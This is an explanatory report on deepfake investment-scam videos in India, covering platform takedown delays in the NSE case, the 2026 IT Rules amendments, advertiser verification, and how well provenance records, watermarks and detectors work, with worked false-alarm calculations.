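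Once a platform knows that a clip is fake, it can compute a digital fingerprint of it and compare new uploads with that fingerprint. This catches plain copies but can miss a version that someone has cropped, recaptioned or recorded off a screen. The fake video of BSE's chief executive, Sundararaman Ramamurthy, kept coming back in early 2026 although the exchange was working with the police and the platforms to remove it, according to LatestLY. Either the platforms were not matching copies well, or the fraudsters had altered the clip enough to get through. Fakes are harder to catch on messaging apps. WhatsApp encrypts messages so the company can't read them, and it depends on group members to report fake videos. NSE found a similar video of Chauhan in a WhatsApp group with 175 members.

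Facial recognition can help with new clips that don't match anything on file. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began testing it on suspected scam advertisements in October 2024. The software compares faces in the advertisement with the profile pictures of public figures. Banks pay celebrities to appear in real advertisements, so even after a match the platform has to judge whether the offer is a scam. The person also has to be on the platform's list, and the head of a stock exchange is a less obvious choice than a film star.

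Users can report what the software misses, but platforms don't always act on their reports. In *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (2025), Reuters cited an internal Meta estimate from 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of these reports. The rate for advertisements could be higher or lower, since these reports concerned messages.

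If none of this works, the person in the video can complain, a regulator or the police can refer the post to the platform, or a court can order its removal. These routes have more legal force, but someone in authority must first notice the fake.

### The pages NSE reported

In its suit against Meta, Telegram, LINE and others, NSE told the court that platforms usually took 5 to 15 days to remove a fake advertisement after a report, and in a few cases more than 17. NSE's security team had learned of the fake Chauhan advertisements on 3 April 2024. NSE went to the cyber police two days later, sent one of the defendants a list of links on 22 April, and warned the public on 10 June before suing.

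The order lists 11 Facebook pages with the dates on which NSE reported them and Meta took them down.

| Pages | Days from report to removal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 16 |
| 2 | Still up when NSE sued |

The nine pages with both a report date and a removal date came down after 12 days on average. Six of them, which NSE reported on 16 April, came down together on 2 May, 16 days later, so Meta may have handled them as a batch. A seventh page, reported the same day, came down in two days. The page that disappeared within hours shows that Meta could act quickly, and that the longer delays had more to do with how it handled the reports than with any technical limit.

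This is one side's evidence in a lawsuit, and NSE had reason to include the worst cases. The list also covers pages that used NSE's name and logo, some of which may not have carried a deepfake.

Fraudsters could also replace pages faster than Meta removed them. Seven of the 11 pages on the list were called "Stock Analyst", four of them with a number from 2 to 5 added, which suggests the fraudsters created them in bulk. NSE gave the court another list of pages that were still running the fake videos. These had names such as "Brian Frank 2" and "Karen Tom 4", so a search for "NSE" would not have found them.

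On 16 July 2024 the court ordered the platforms to remove the deepfake videos of NSE's CEO. ThePrint reported that they had to delete infringing content within ten hours of a complaint from NSE. Meta had argued that it had only a limited role in deciding whether content was legal, according to BananaIP's *Court Directs Meta to Take Down Deepfake Videos of NSE CEO*. The court held that Meta must act on such complaints anyway, and ordered the platforms to disclose who was behind the videos.

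The order helped NSE because the exchange could start the ten-hour period itself, without going back to a judge for every new page. It did not help BSE or Nirmala Sitharaman, whose face appears in most of the known Indian loss cases. In September 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology cited the order in an advisory to all platforms. The ministry told them to start removing content as soon as they saw the need, without waiting for the legal time limit to expire, according to the law firm JSA (2024).

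### The hours before anyone reports it

Suppose a fake advertisement gets 10,000 views an hour, someone reports it after 24 hours, and the platform removes it three hours later. Of its 270,000 views, 240,000 (89 percent) came before the report, so removing it as soon as it was reported would have prevented only the other 11 percent. The table shows how these figures change with different reporting and removal delays.

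| Hours until the report | Hours from report to removal | Total views | Share seen before the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 384 (16 days, as for six of NSE's pages) | 4,080,000 | 6% |
| 24 | 36 | 600,000 | 40% |
| 24 | 10 | 340,000 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 | 270,000 | 89% |
| 6 | 3 | 90,000 | 67% |

When platforms took 16 days to remove a reported fake, that delay was a far bigger problem than the time taken to find the fake, and a legal deadline was worthwhile. Once a platform actually removes fakes within three hours of a report, a shorter deadline would achieve little, but finding the fake after six hours instead of 24 would cut its views by two-thirds.

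Views don't arrive at a constant rate. An advertisement runs until its budget is spent, and a shared video usually gets most of its views early, which makes quick discovery even more valuable. The calculation also leaves out victims who have already joined a chat group. Removing the video doesn't remove them from the group, and the man in Kozhikode paid 30 times over 17 months after seeing such a video.

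### What Indian law requires

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post if they follow the due diligence requirements in the IT Rules of 2021. The government amended those rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later, according to SCC Online (2026).

The amendment introduced the term "synthetically generated information", which means audio or visual material created or altered by computer that appears real and shows a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take as real. This includes deepfakes and voice clones. Because the definition doesn't mention AI, it may also cover a deceptive recut made with ordinary software, but routine editing in good faith is exempt. An unaltered photograph of a minister beside an invented quotation seems to fall outside the definition, though the older rules against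 unlawful content still apply.

The deadlines depend on who asks. The table follows Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*.

| What starts the clock | Time to act |
|---|---|
| Complaint about impersonation, altered images or nudity | 2 hours |
| Court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 3 hours (previously 36) |
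| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 7 days |

The two-hour rule applies when the person shown, or someone acting for them, complains. On paper, Ramamurthy could therefore get a fake of himself removed faster than the police could. A viewer who recognises the fake cannot invoke the rule, although viewers see the clip first.

India's new rules also give platforms duties that apply before anyone complains. The largest platforms must ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer before publication, and prominently label synthetic content. A fraudster won't declare a fake, so catching investment scams at this stage depends on the platform's own check. Raghuvanshi explains that the rules require embedded metadata or a similar mark of origin, and forbid its removal. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *India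 introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, describes wider duties to detect unlawful synthetic content proactively.

Platforms have a less noticed duty to preserve evidence, such as logs, when they suspend an account for unlawful synthetic content. If they also kept the video and a record of who paid to promote it, police could establish whether a victim had seen a deepfake, which they can't currently do from the complaint data.

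A platform that breaks the rules risks losing its protection under Section 79. That doesn't make it guilty of fraud or bound to repay victims, but it can no longer rely on the section when someone sues or prosecutes it. The amendment also makes clear that a platform keeps its protection if it removes content in compliance with the rules. Platforms therefore have a legal reason to remove fakes but almost none to avoid deleting lawful posts.

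In August 2026 a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, restated the shorter deadlines and mentioned two government detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak (IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules*, 2026). No official seems to have published how often platforms meet the deadlines. Also in August, an official said the ministry might separately bring into force a proposed rule requiring platforms to follow its advisories or risk legal action (Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

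### Notices through Sahyog

Indian officials can seek the removal of a post in two ways, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the government order platforms to block content on specified grounds, such as national security and public order. Section 79 covers unlawful content in general, so it fits investment fraud better. Under it, an official notifies the platform that a post is unlawful, and the platform can lose its protection from liability for users' posts if it leaves the post up.

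Most of these notices go through Sahyog, a portal that I4C set up. Only the relevant ministry or state government can send them, and each is supposed to review its notices periodically, according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). Officials used the portal to flag 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, and the states flagged more than 82 percent of them.

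It isn't clear how many of these were investment scams. Ranjan (2026), in *Cybercrime crackdown*, reports that I4C flagged about 51,000 addresses linked to cyber fraud, critical infrastructure and stock-investment scams combined, about 17 percent of the total. The states will have flagged some investment scams as well. Neither report counts impersonation separately, or gives the share of flagged posts that platforms removed or how long removal took.

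X, formerly Twitter, told a court that it received 29,118 Indian government requests between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641, or 91 percent, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. X had a reason to report a high rate, since it was trying to show that it did not intend to defy Indian law. The figure covers requests of every kind and doesn't show how quickly X complied.

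### SEBI's referrals

SEBI can't delete posts itself. It has to find a post, decide that it breaks securities rules and ask the platform to act. In March, exchange4media's *SEBI takes down 1.2 lakh misleading finfluencer posts, steps up AI surveillance* (2026) reported that SEBI had "removed" more than 1.2 lakh posts, up from 70,000 in late 2024. The Finance Ministry instead told Parliament that SEBI had "escalated" about 1.33 lakh items to platforms by February 2026, according to *SEBI Flags 1.33 Lakh Misleading Social Media Posts on Securities* (Devi, 2026).

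The difference matters because an escalated post may still be online. SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said that platforms had cooperated, but neither account gives the share of posts removed or how long removal took. If both counts are running totals, SEBI referred about 63,000 items in roughly the 15 months to February 2026, or around 140 a day. Most were probably posts by unregistered "finfluencers" giving investment tips under their own names. Such posts can mislead investors badly, but they are not impersonation, so the total is not a count of deepfakes.

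Accounts also conflict on whether SEBI uses AI to find the posts. According to exchange4media, the regulator has built an AI tool called Sudarshan, which scans audio, video and text across platforms and flags violations in real time. Three weeks later, Devi reported that the Finance Ministry had told Parliament SEBI was not currently using AI tools to track misleading content. The ministry may have relied on an old briefing, or Sudarshan may have been built but not yet be in regular use. If it does work in real time, it could shorten the 24 hours in the example above, and SEBI could show this by publishing how old each post was when Sudarshan found it.

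The ministry added that SEBI keeps no data on what investors lose to people who impersonate registered firms. Even a complete record of removals would therefore not show whether removing posts reduces losses.

### What platforms' own figures leave out

Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India between January and June 2026, up from 28,000 in the same period a year earlier, according to the company's transparency figures. The increase does not necessarily mean that Meta became better at tackling unlawful content.

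But the figure probably includes few scam advertisements. Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* covers posts that broke a country's law but not Meta's own policies. Fraud breaks those policies, so Meta probably counts fake investment advertisements elsewhere. Meta attributes the higher volumes in a few countries to laws that require it to restrict content automatically and at scale.

Indian officials flagged 298,000 addresses on all platforms between March and July, and Meta alone restricted 18 times as many items between January and June. This suggests that Meta's software restricts many copies of each post that an official flags. The periods overlap only partly, and other people can also report unlawful posts, but those facts are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

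Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in five countries in 2025, according to a news report that Infinity Compliance reposted as *‘Indians rank 2nd as global cybercrime targets’*. Meta also said in July 2026 that it had blocked more than 160,000 advertiser accounts in India over a year, The Wire reported. It was responding to an outcry over advertisements that exploited children, so this figure is not a count of fraudsters.

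Totals like these can rise because a platform is catching more fraud or because fraudsters are making more accounts. A fraudster who opens a new account after every removal can add a hundred to the count over a few months while the number of scam advertisements online stays the same. More useful measures would be how many times people saw a scam advertisement before its removal and how old it was when the platform found it.

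### What scam advertising is worth to Meta

The most detailed account so far of a platform's incentives is a November 2025 Reuters report by Jeff Horwitz, based on internal Meta documents he had obtained. In one, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In another, it estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

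According to documents reviewed by Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95 percent probability that the advertiser was a fraudster. Meta charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold more for their advertisements, to discourage them. Reuters also found that a team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost more than 0.15 percent of Meta's revenue. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk alone brought in $3.5 billion every six months.

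Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, and said the 0.15 percent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent worldwide in 18 months and that Meta had removed 134 million scam advertisements so far in 2025.

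Stone may well be right that the estimate was too high, but Meta did not publish a corrected one. The estimate also covers illegal casinos, fake shops and banned medicines in every country, so we can't use it to work out what fake endorsements earn in India. A fall in user reports is encouraging, but people may also stop reporting scams if their earlier reports achieved nothing.

If 100 advertisers each had an 80 percent chance of being a fraudster, Meta's 95 percent threshold would leave them all running, though about 80 of them would be fraudsters. Banning them all would remove about 20 honest businesses, which would be especially harmful to small shops that find most of their customers on Instagram. A company that weighed both harms might choose a threshold below 95 percent, but whatever threshold it chose, it would earn money from every doubtful advertiser it left up.

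Higher ad prices are a weak deterrent for investment fraud in particular. The larger group of call centres in the "Scam Empire" leak took roughly $9,000 from each victim and paid about $1,000 for each new depositor. Very few honest brokers could afford to pay that much for a customer, so fraudsters can often outbid them to reach 60-year-olds with savings, even with a penalty added.

### Checking who pays

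Advertiser verification requires proof of identity and, for financial advertisements, a licence, so platforms rely less on estimating whether an advertiser is a fraudster.

Of the countries compared here, the UK was the first to try checking advertisers' licences. Since September 2021, Google has accepted UK advertisements for financial services only from firms authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator, with some exceptions. Other large platforms, including Meta, later promised to do the same. Yet victims in the UK reported 537 investment frauds in 2024 that used a well-known person's identity. Some of those may have started on platforms that did not verify advertisers, or in ordinary posts. Licence checks also apply only to advertisements that the platform recognises as financial, and the advertisements the call centres used often looked like news stories about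 a celebrity.

Taiwan's 2024 anti-fraud law requires platforms to verify advertisers and disclose who commissioned and paid for each advertisement. In May 2025 its digital ministry fined Meta NT$1 million, about $33,000, for advertisements that lacked this information. The fine is tiny for Meta, but the ministry can impose it again for every violation.

A second Reuters investigation, *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers, documents show* (2025), reports Meta's internal analysis of the law's effect. Scam advertising in Taiwan fell sharply after verification began, but some of the advertisements Meta had blocked there went to users in other countries instead. The law worked for Taiwanese investors, but scam advertising worldwide fell by less than Taiwan's figures suggest. This is the clearest sign so far that verifying advertisers in one country may push some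 fraud into countries that don't.

The same documents explain why Meta did not verify all advertisers voluntarily. Staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to set up, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8 percent of revenue. Reuters also reported that when Japan was considering such a law, Meta staff searched the company's public advertisement library for terms regulators were likely to use, and deleted the scams they found. Meta replied, correctly, that deleting a scam from the library also removes it from the platform. These deletions reduce the number of scams online, but they also make the library an unreliable way for regulators to measure how common scams are.

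In September 2025 Singapore's police issued their first directive under the Online Criminal Harms Act, ordering Meta to act against Facebook accounts, advertisements and pages that impersonated government officials. Meta had to strengthen its use of facial recognition and prioritise reports from users in Singapore, or face a fine of up to S$1 million. Police had counted 1,762 cases of officials being impersonated in the first half of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Many of those cases involved phone calls rather than Facebook, so a count of impersonation advertisements before and after the directive would be a better measure of its effect.

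India's approach is closest to Britain's. In March 2025 the securities regulator, SEBI, told registered firms to update the contact details it holds for them, so that Google and Meta could verify the firms before accepting their investment advertisements. In mid-2025 Meta began to require this verification for advertisers who target Indian investors. In November SEBI asked the large platforms to let only registered firms advertise investments. There seem to be no figures comparing scam advertising in India before and after these changes.

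Scammers can avoid a check on securities advertisements by promoting something else, such as the fake welfare schemes that I4C warned about in October 2026. They may have switched because investment advertisements had become harder to place, although welfare scams could also have grown for other reasons, such as real schemes in the news. Verifying the identity of every advertiser would close this gap. Fraudsters could still rent verified accounts, as they now rent bank accounts, but renting costs money and leaves a person for the police to question.

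### Wrongful removal and censorship

The strongest objections concern how India removes content more than whether it should remove scams. X went to court over the Sahyog portal, arguing that officials were using Section 79 to get around the safeguards in Section 69A. X cited *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, a 2015 Supreme Court judgment on free speech online (JURIST, *India dispatch*, 2025). The Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in September 2025 and called the portal a lawful administrative mechanism (Digital Policy Alert, *Karnataka High Court dismissed X Corp’s writ petition*). X appealed, and in March 2026 the court asked the government to respond (The South First, *Karnataka HC seeks Union government’s response on X Corp’s petition*, 2026). The Quint reported that the court would hear a challenge by the news publishers' group DIGIPUB alongside the appeal.

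The government defends the three-hour deadline by citing the volume of posts. Its fact-checking unit calculated that Indian users of Meta's platforms post 78,703 items every 68 seconds, and argued that on average one of these might be unlawful. At that rate, users would post about 230,000 unlawful items in six months. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in the first half of 2026, about 24 times as many, so either the government's assumption was far too low or the software is restricting many items that it shouldn't.

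Some of the restricted content was plainly political. Surya and Usmani describe a film critic in Tamil Nadu whose satirical post about a political party became unavailable in India within hours of a government request. They also describe a Delhi user who posted a video on women's reservation, which Meta restricted without telling him who had asked. Singh reports similar restrictions on posts by journalists, political parties and activists in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*. The Software Freedom Law Center, a digital rights group, found that most of the content taken down after youth protests in 2026 was political. The government replies that most of what I4C flagged over two years involved cross-border financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. Both could be right, since I4C sends only a small part of the notices and the centre's analysis covered a particular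 period.

SFLC.in's *Censorship by Uncertainty* (2026) warns that takedowns and account restrictions increasingly affect independent journalists. Automated matching could also catch reporting on fraud. A fact-checker who shows a fake video of Sitharaman to debunk it is posting the same footage as the fraudster, and a platform with three hours to act and no penalty for removing too much has little reason to tell them apart.

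These are good reasons to limit the fast-track powers, but they apply much less to investment advertisements. An advertisement is a paid commercial offer, and India already requires anyone who sells investment advice to register. Asking for a registration number doesn't require an official to decide whether a political claim is true. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a survey of 409 laws and policies on false information, found that new regulation since 2023 has moved from judging individual claims towards regulating platforms' systems and marks of origin. They also note that Indian judges struck down a measure that let officials determine what was true. Advertiser verification is less likely to be struck down, but small traders without formal papers may find it hard to pass.

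People whose posts disappear also need to know why. India is one of seven places where Meta doesn't tell users which authority asked for a restriction, mainly for legal and regulatory reasons. On 2 December 2026, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported that the ministry had advised platforms to share the government's notices with affected users, including the alleged violation. The advisory doesn't cover blocking orders under Section 69A. Sharing notices about fraud would hinder investigators little, since scammers learn of the removal anyway when their advertisements stop running. It would also let an honest broker wrongly taken for an impostor know whom to contact.

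## Can watermarks, provenance records and detection software expose the fakes?

These tools can expose some fakes, but they probably miss many of those that investment scammers use. A watermark or provenance record helps only if the tool that made the fake added one, and a fraudster can choose a tool that doesn't. Detection software doesn't need such a mark, and one detector tested in November 2026 caught about four in five voice fakes of public figures on social media, far better than earlier detectors. But if only one video in 100 were fake, most of the videos it flagged would be real.

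### Signed records of origin

A provenance record is a verifiable account of a file's origin and edits. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Viewers see these records labelled as Content Credentials.

Suppose an exchange films its chief executive with a camera that supports the standard. The process, which the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, defines in detail, works roughly like this:

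1. The camera computes a hash of the video. This is a short string of digits that depends on the whole file, so changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
2. It writes a list of statements, called assertions, about the file. They can include the camera model, any edits and whether AI generated the footage. The hash goes on the list too.
3. It bundles references to these statements into a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds.
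4. Later, a viewer's software uses the matching public key to check the signature, and looks for the signer's certificate issuer on a list of trusted ones. It then computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record.

If someone replaces the soundtrack, the hashes no longer match and the software reports the mismatch. An honest editor whose software supports the standard adds a second signed record that describes the changes.

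A valid provenance record proves that a particular signer vouched for the statements in it and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't prove that the statements are true, as C2PA stresses. It also can't expose a cheapfake that uses an unaltered video, such as a genuine, signed clip under a false headline, because the video will pass every check.

A missing provenance record proves almost nothing, because most videos never had one and records can be lost in ordinary sharing or removed on purpose. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record elsewhere and link the video to it through a watermark or a fingerprint of the video's content.

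### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive changes that destroy an attached record. In SynthID, Google DeepMind's system, one neural network adjusts the pixels of a finished image too slightly for people to notice, and a second network looks for the adjustments. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way by October 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025).

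A watermark can be invisible to people and still easy for software to find. In a simplified example, watermarking software divides an image into 10,000 small patches and uses a secret list to label each one "lighter" or "darker". It then shifts each patch slightly in the listed direction. In an unmarked image, about 5,000 patches will match the list by chance, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 150. In a marked image, perhaps 5,500 will match. No single patch reveals the mark, but a total that high would essentially never occur by chance.

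The checker needs a threshold. If it reports a watermark whenever more than 5,155 patches agree, it will wrongly flag one unmarked image in 1,000. It will usually still detect the mark if processing weakens the signal until only 5,200 patches agree, but will usually miss it if only 5,050 do.

SynthID's networks learn a more complicated pattern, but Gowal and colleagues also set the detection threshold so that about one unmarked image in 1,000 is wrongly flagged. They tested a version of the system on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday change, such as compression. The detector found 99.98 percent of the marks when the strength of the changes varied, and 99.72 percent when every change was at its harshest. These figures are for still images, and don't show how well a mark survives in a cloned voice.

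OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has added SynthID watermarks to its images since May 2026 and to supported audio since July, alongside Content Credentials. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes OpenAI's public tool that checks files for both. If the tool finds either, OpenAI's software generated or exported the file. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive.

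Even a positive result doesn't prove deceit. An honest translation of a minister's speech made with the same software would carry the same watermark as a scam. But a positive result could help the police, who often have only a victim's description of a "fake video". It would show that AI was involved and which company's software to ask about.

Most of these checkers recognise only one company's output. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found this with the public tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok, so a suspicious viewer would have to try several. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies, including the voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no public checker. Of the rest, only one company's checker recognised every test image made with that company's software.

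Better checkers would still miss fakes made with software that adds no mark, and fraudsters have an obvious reason to choose such software. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* (2026) says many makers of image tools have little incentive to join OpenAI's scheme.

### What happens to marks on social media

Even when a tool marks its output, viewers may never learn of the mark. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it carried a Content Credentials record. They posted it on eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, "Altered or synthetic content", and they had to click to see it in the description.

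This was a single clip, but larger audits found similar problems.

| Test | What the testers posted | What the platforms did |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One AI video on eight platforms | None kept the record, and one showed a notice |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | Labelled 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 AI images and videos on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14% |

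All five platforms in Indicator's first audit had promised to label AI content. By the second audit, all but Instagram had improved.

Much of the failure comes from incompatible formats. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, explains that Meta's AI tools record an image's origin in one kind of metadata, while OpenAI's and Google's use another. Instagram seemed to read only the first kind, and LinkedIn only the second. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's version. Companies could fix this quickly, and new laws in India, the EU and California give them more reason to.

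All the fakes in these tests came from companies that support marking, so the results are a best case for identifying scam videos. Labels are also attached to the post rather than the file. If a platform strips a video's provenance record, someone who downloads the video and sends it to a WhatsApp group passes on a clip with neither the label nor the record.

### Detecting a fake that has no mark

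A detector is software that has learned from many real and fake examples to tell them apart. It gives each file a score and labels it fake if the score is above a threshold. The Quint's 99 percent for the audio of a Sitharaman clip was such a score. It doesn't mean there is a 99 percent chance that the clip is fake, because that chance also depends on how common fakes are among the clips people check.

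Detectors have often done very well in the laboratory and badly elsewhere. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected files that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Many came from users of TrueMedia, a free checking service that Factly used on the clip of Sitharaman and the Reserve Bank governor. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages.

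A detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on average. AASIST, a well-known voice detector, fell from 1.00 on its original test to 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

Commercial detectors did better. The most accurate ones correctly classified 78 percent of the videos, 89 percent of the audio and 82 percent of the images. The audio figure probably overstates their accuracy, because when the researchers couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The files were harder to judge than average, since people tend to submit a clip for checking when they can't decide whether it's real.

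Recent training data makes a large difference. After Chandra and colleagues retrained AASIST on part of their collection, it judged 84 percent of the remaining audio correctly. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) adjusted a simple open-source image detector and reached 81 percent accuracy, almost level with the best commercial one. But detectors will need retraining as long as fraudsters get new tools.

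### Indian languages and phone audio

Voice detection matters most for fakes of Indian ministers, because many of these fakes put a synthetic voice over genuine footage. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected real and fake speech by 180 public figures from seven social media platforms in 14 languages. They tested 11 published detectors and reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged. Guessing gives 50 percent. All 11 detectors scored between 40 and 50 percent, including one that had scored 0.15 percent on a standard laboratory test. The three detectors they compared by language scored between 37 and 47 percent on Hindi.

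A newer detector is far better. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their company's commercial voice detector on ten public collections, including Li and colleagues' clips, on which its equal error rate was 11 percent. The table gives the detector's results at its normal threshold.

| Clips | Fakes caught | Genuine clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
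| Laboratory speech, including phone and messaging-app compression | 99.94% | 0.16% |
| Laboratory fakes in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu | 99.998% | No genuine clips in the set |
| Social media clips, 14 languages | 79% | 4.3% |
| Social media clips, Hindi only | 79% | 0.3% |

The detector missed only 17 of 741,594 laboratory fakes in the four Indian languages, but about one in five of the Hindi fakes from social media. Three voice programs made all the laboratory fakes, while the social media fakes came from unknown, largely commercial programs and often had music or noise mixed in. The 79 percent caught on social media is therefore a much better guide to scam advertisements, although Hindi was one of the smaller groups in Li and colleagues' collection. The collection's 14 languages also leave out Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, which many people speak in the southern states where most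 of the known Indian victims lived.

Compression probably doesn't explain the drop. The same detector judged 99.96 percent of the laboratory clips correctly after compression of the kind WhatsApp uses, and 99.79 percent at a lower quality typical of poor connections. Compression affects simpler detectors more. Telephone-style compression raised the equal error rate of one from 9.5 to 23.5 percent in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026). *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) also reports more errors at lower audio quality. With some compression methods, most of the errors were genuine speech judged fake, which is a serious problem for anyone checking a real voice message from a relative or bank.

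A speaker's accent may also affect detection. Kumar, Verma and More (2025), in *IndieFake Dataset*, argue that detectors struggle in South Asia because their training data has too few accents. To help fix this, they released 27 hours of real and fake English speech from 50 Indian speakers.

Neural Defend's detector gives one verdict for a whole file, so it can also miss a fake in which someone has replaced only one sentence of a genuine interview. In one collection, it caught 4 percent of the fakes in which less than a tenth of the clip was synthetic. Selvarajan and colleagues recommend checking such recordings segment by segment.

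Lowering the threshold would catch few of the missed fakes. The detector scores each speech clip from 0 (genuine) to 1 (fake), and half of the social media fakes it missed scored below 0.007.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a platform runs a detector on 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fakes. The detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine videos.

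- Fakes caught: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Genuine videos wrongly flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- Total alarms: 90 + 495 = 585

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 percent, are right. As with people who suspect every video, fakes are so rare that even a small error rate on genuine ones produces most of the alarms. In general, if p is the share of videos that are fake, c the share of fakes that the detector catches and w the share of genuine videos that it wrongly flags, then

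share of alarms that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × w).

The next table applies the formula to other detectors, again with 100 fakes in 10,000 videos. The last two rows use the social media results for Neural Defend's detector.

| Detector | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 99 | 495 | 17% |
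| Neural Defend, 14 languages | 79 | 422 | 16% |
| Neural Defend, Hindi | 79 | 30 | 73% |

Catching nearly every fake barely helps if the detector still flags 5 percent of genuine videos. Reducing false alarms helps far more, so the 0.3 percent false-alarm rate for Hindi is the most encouraging figure in the table. That test is worth repeating on a much larger set of genuine Hindi clips.

A platform that automatically deleted everything the first detector flagged would remove more than five genuine videos for every fake. But the detector could still help human reviewers, who would find 90 of the 100 fakes by checking 585 videos instead of 10,000.

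A detector's alarms are also more often right when there is already some reason for suspicion. Suppose users report 200 videos and half are fake. The first detector would catch 90 fakes and wrongly flag five genuine videos, so about 95 percent of its alarms would be right. Advertisements that show a public figure and promise investment returns are probably a similarly suspicious group, so running a detector on them makes much more sense than running it on every video.

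### A fake exchange chief on WhatsApp

A fraudster might make a deepfake of the head of a stock exchange recommending a share, using an open model that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The model adds no watermark or provenance record, and WhatsApp compresses the clip as it passes through several groups.

A group member who doubts the clip could try all three techniques. Software that reads Content Credentials would find no record, and the watermark checkers from Google and OpenAI would find no mark. Most genuine clips also lack Content Credentials, and a real interview would have no watermark, so neither result should make the member more or less suspicious.

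A detector might recognise the voice as synthetic. But if it performed as well as Neural Defend's did on social media, it would miss about one such fake in five, and a "genuine" verdict might persuade the member to invest. WhatsApp can't read the group's messages, so someone in the group has to run the check.

The member can judge the clip more quickly and reliably by the rule that exchange chiefs don't recommend shares. But the police can't use that rule to work out how someone made the clip.

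Public records of these cases rarely include any technical check. The OECD's incident monitor classifies the April 2026 video of BSE's chief, Sundararaman Ramamurthy, as AI-generated because news coverage mentioned deepfake technology. A detection result for the file or a match with the original footage would be better evidence, and BSE could publish either with its next warning.

### Signing the genuine videos

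An exchange can sign its own videos, though it can't make fraudsters mark their fakes. If BSE attached Content Credentials to every official recording of Ramamurthy, anyone could confirm that a clip came from BSE and that nobody had altered it. In theory, a clip without the signature would then be suspect.

Whether signatures can expose fakes depends on how many signed videos still show their signature when they reach viewers. Suppose 100 genuine clips and 100 fakes of an exchange chief are circulating.

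| Genuine clips that still show a signature | Clips without one | Share of those that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 50% |
| 50 | 150 | 67% |
| 95 | 105 | 95% |

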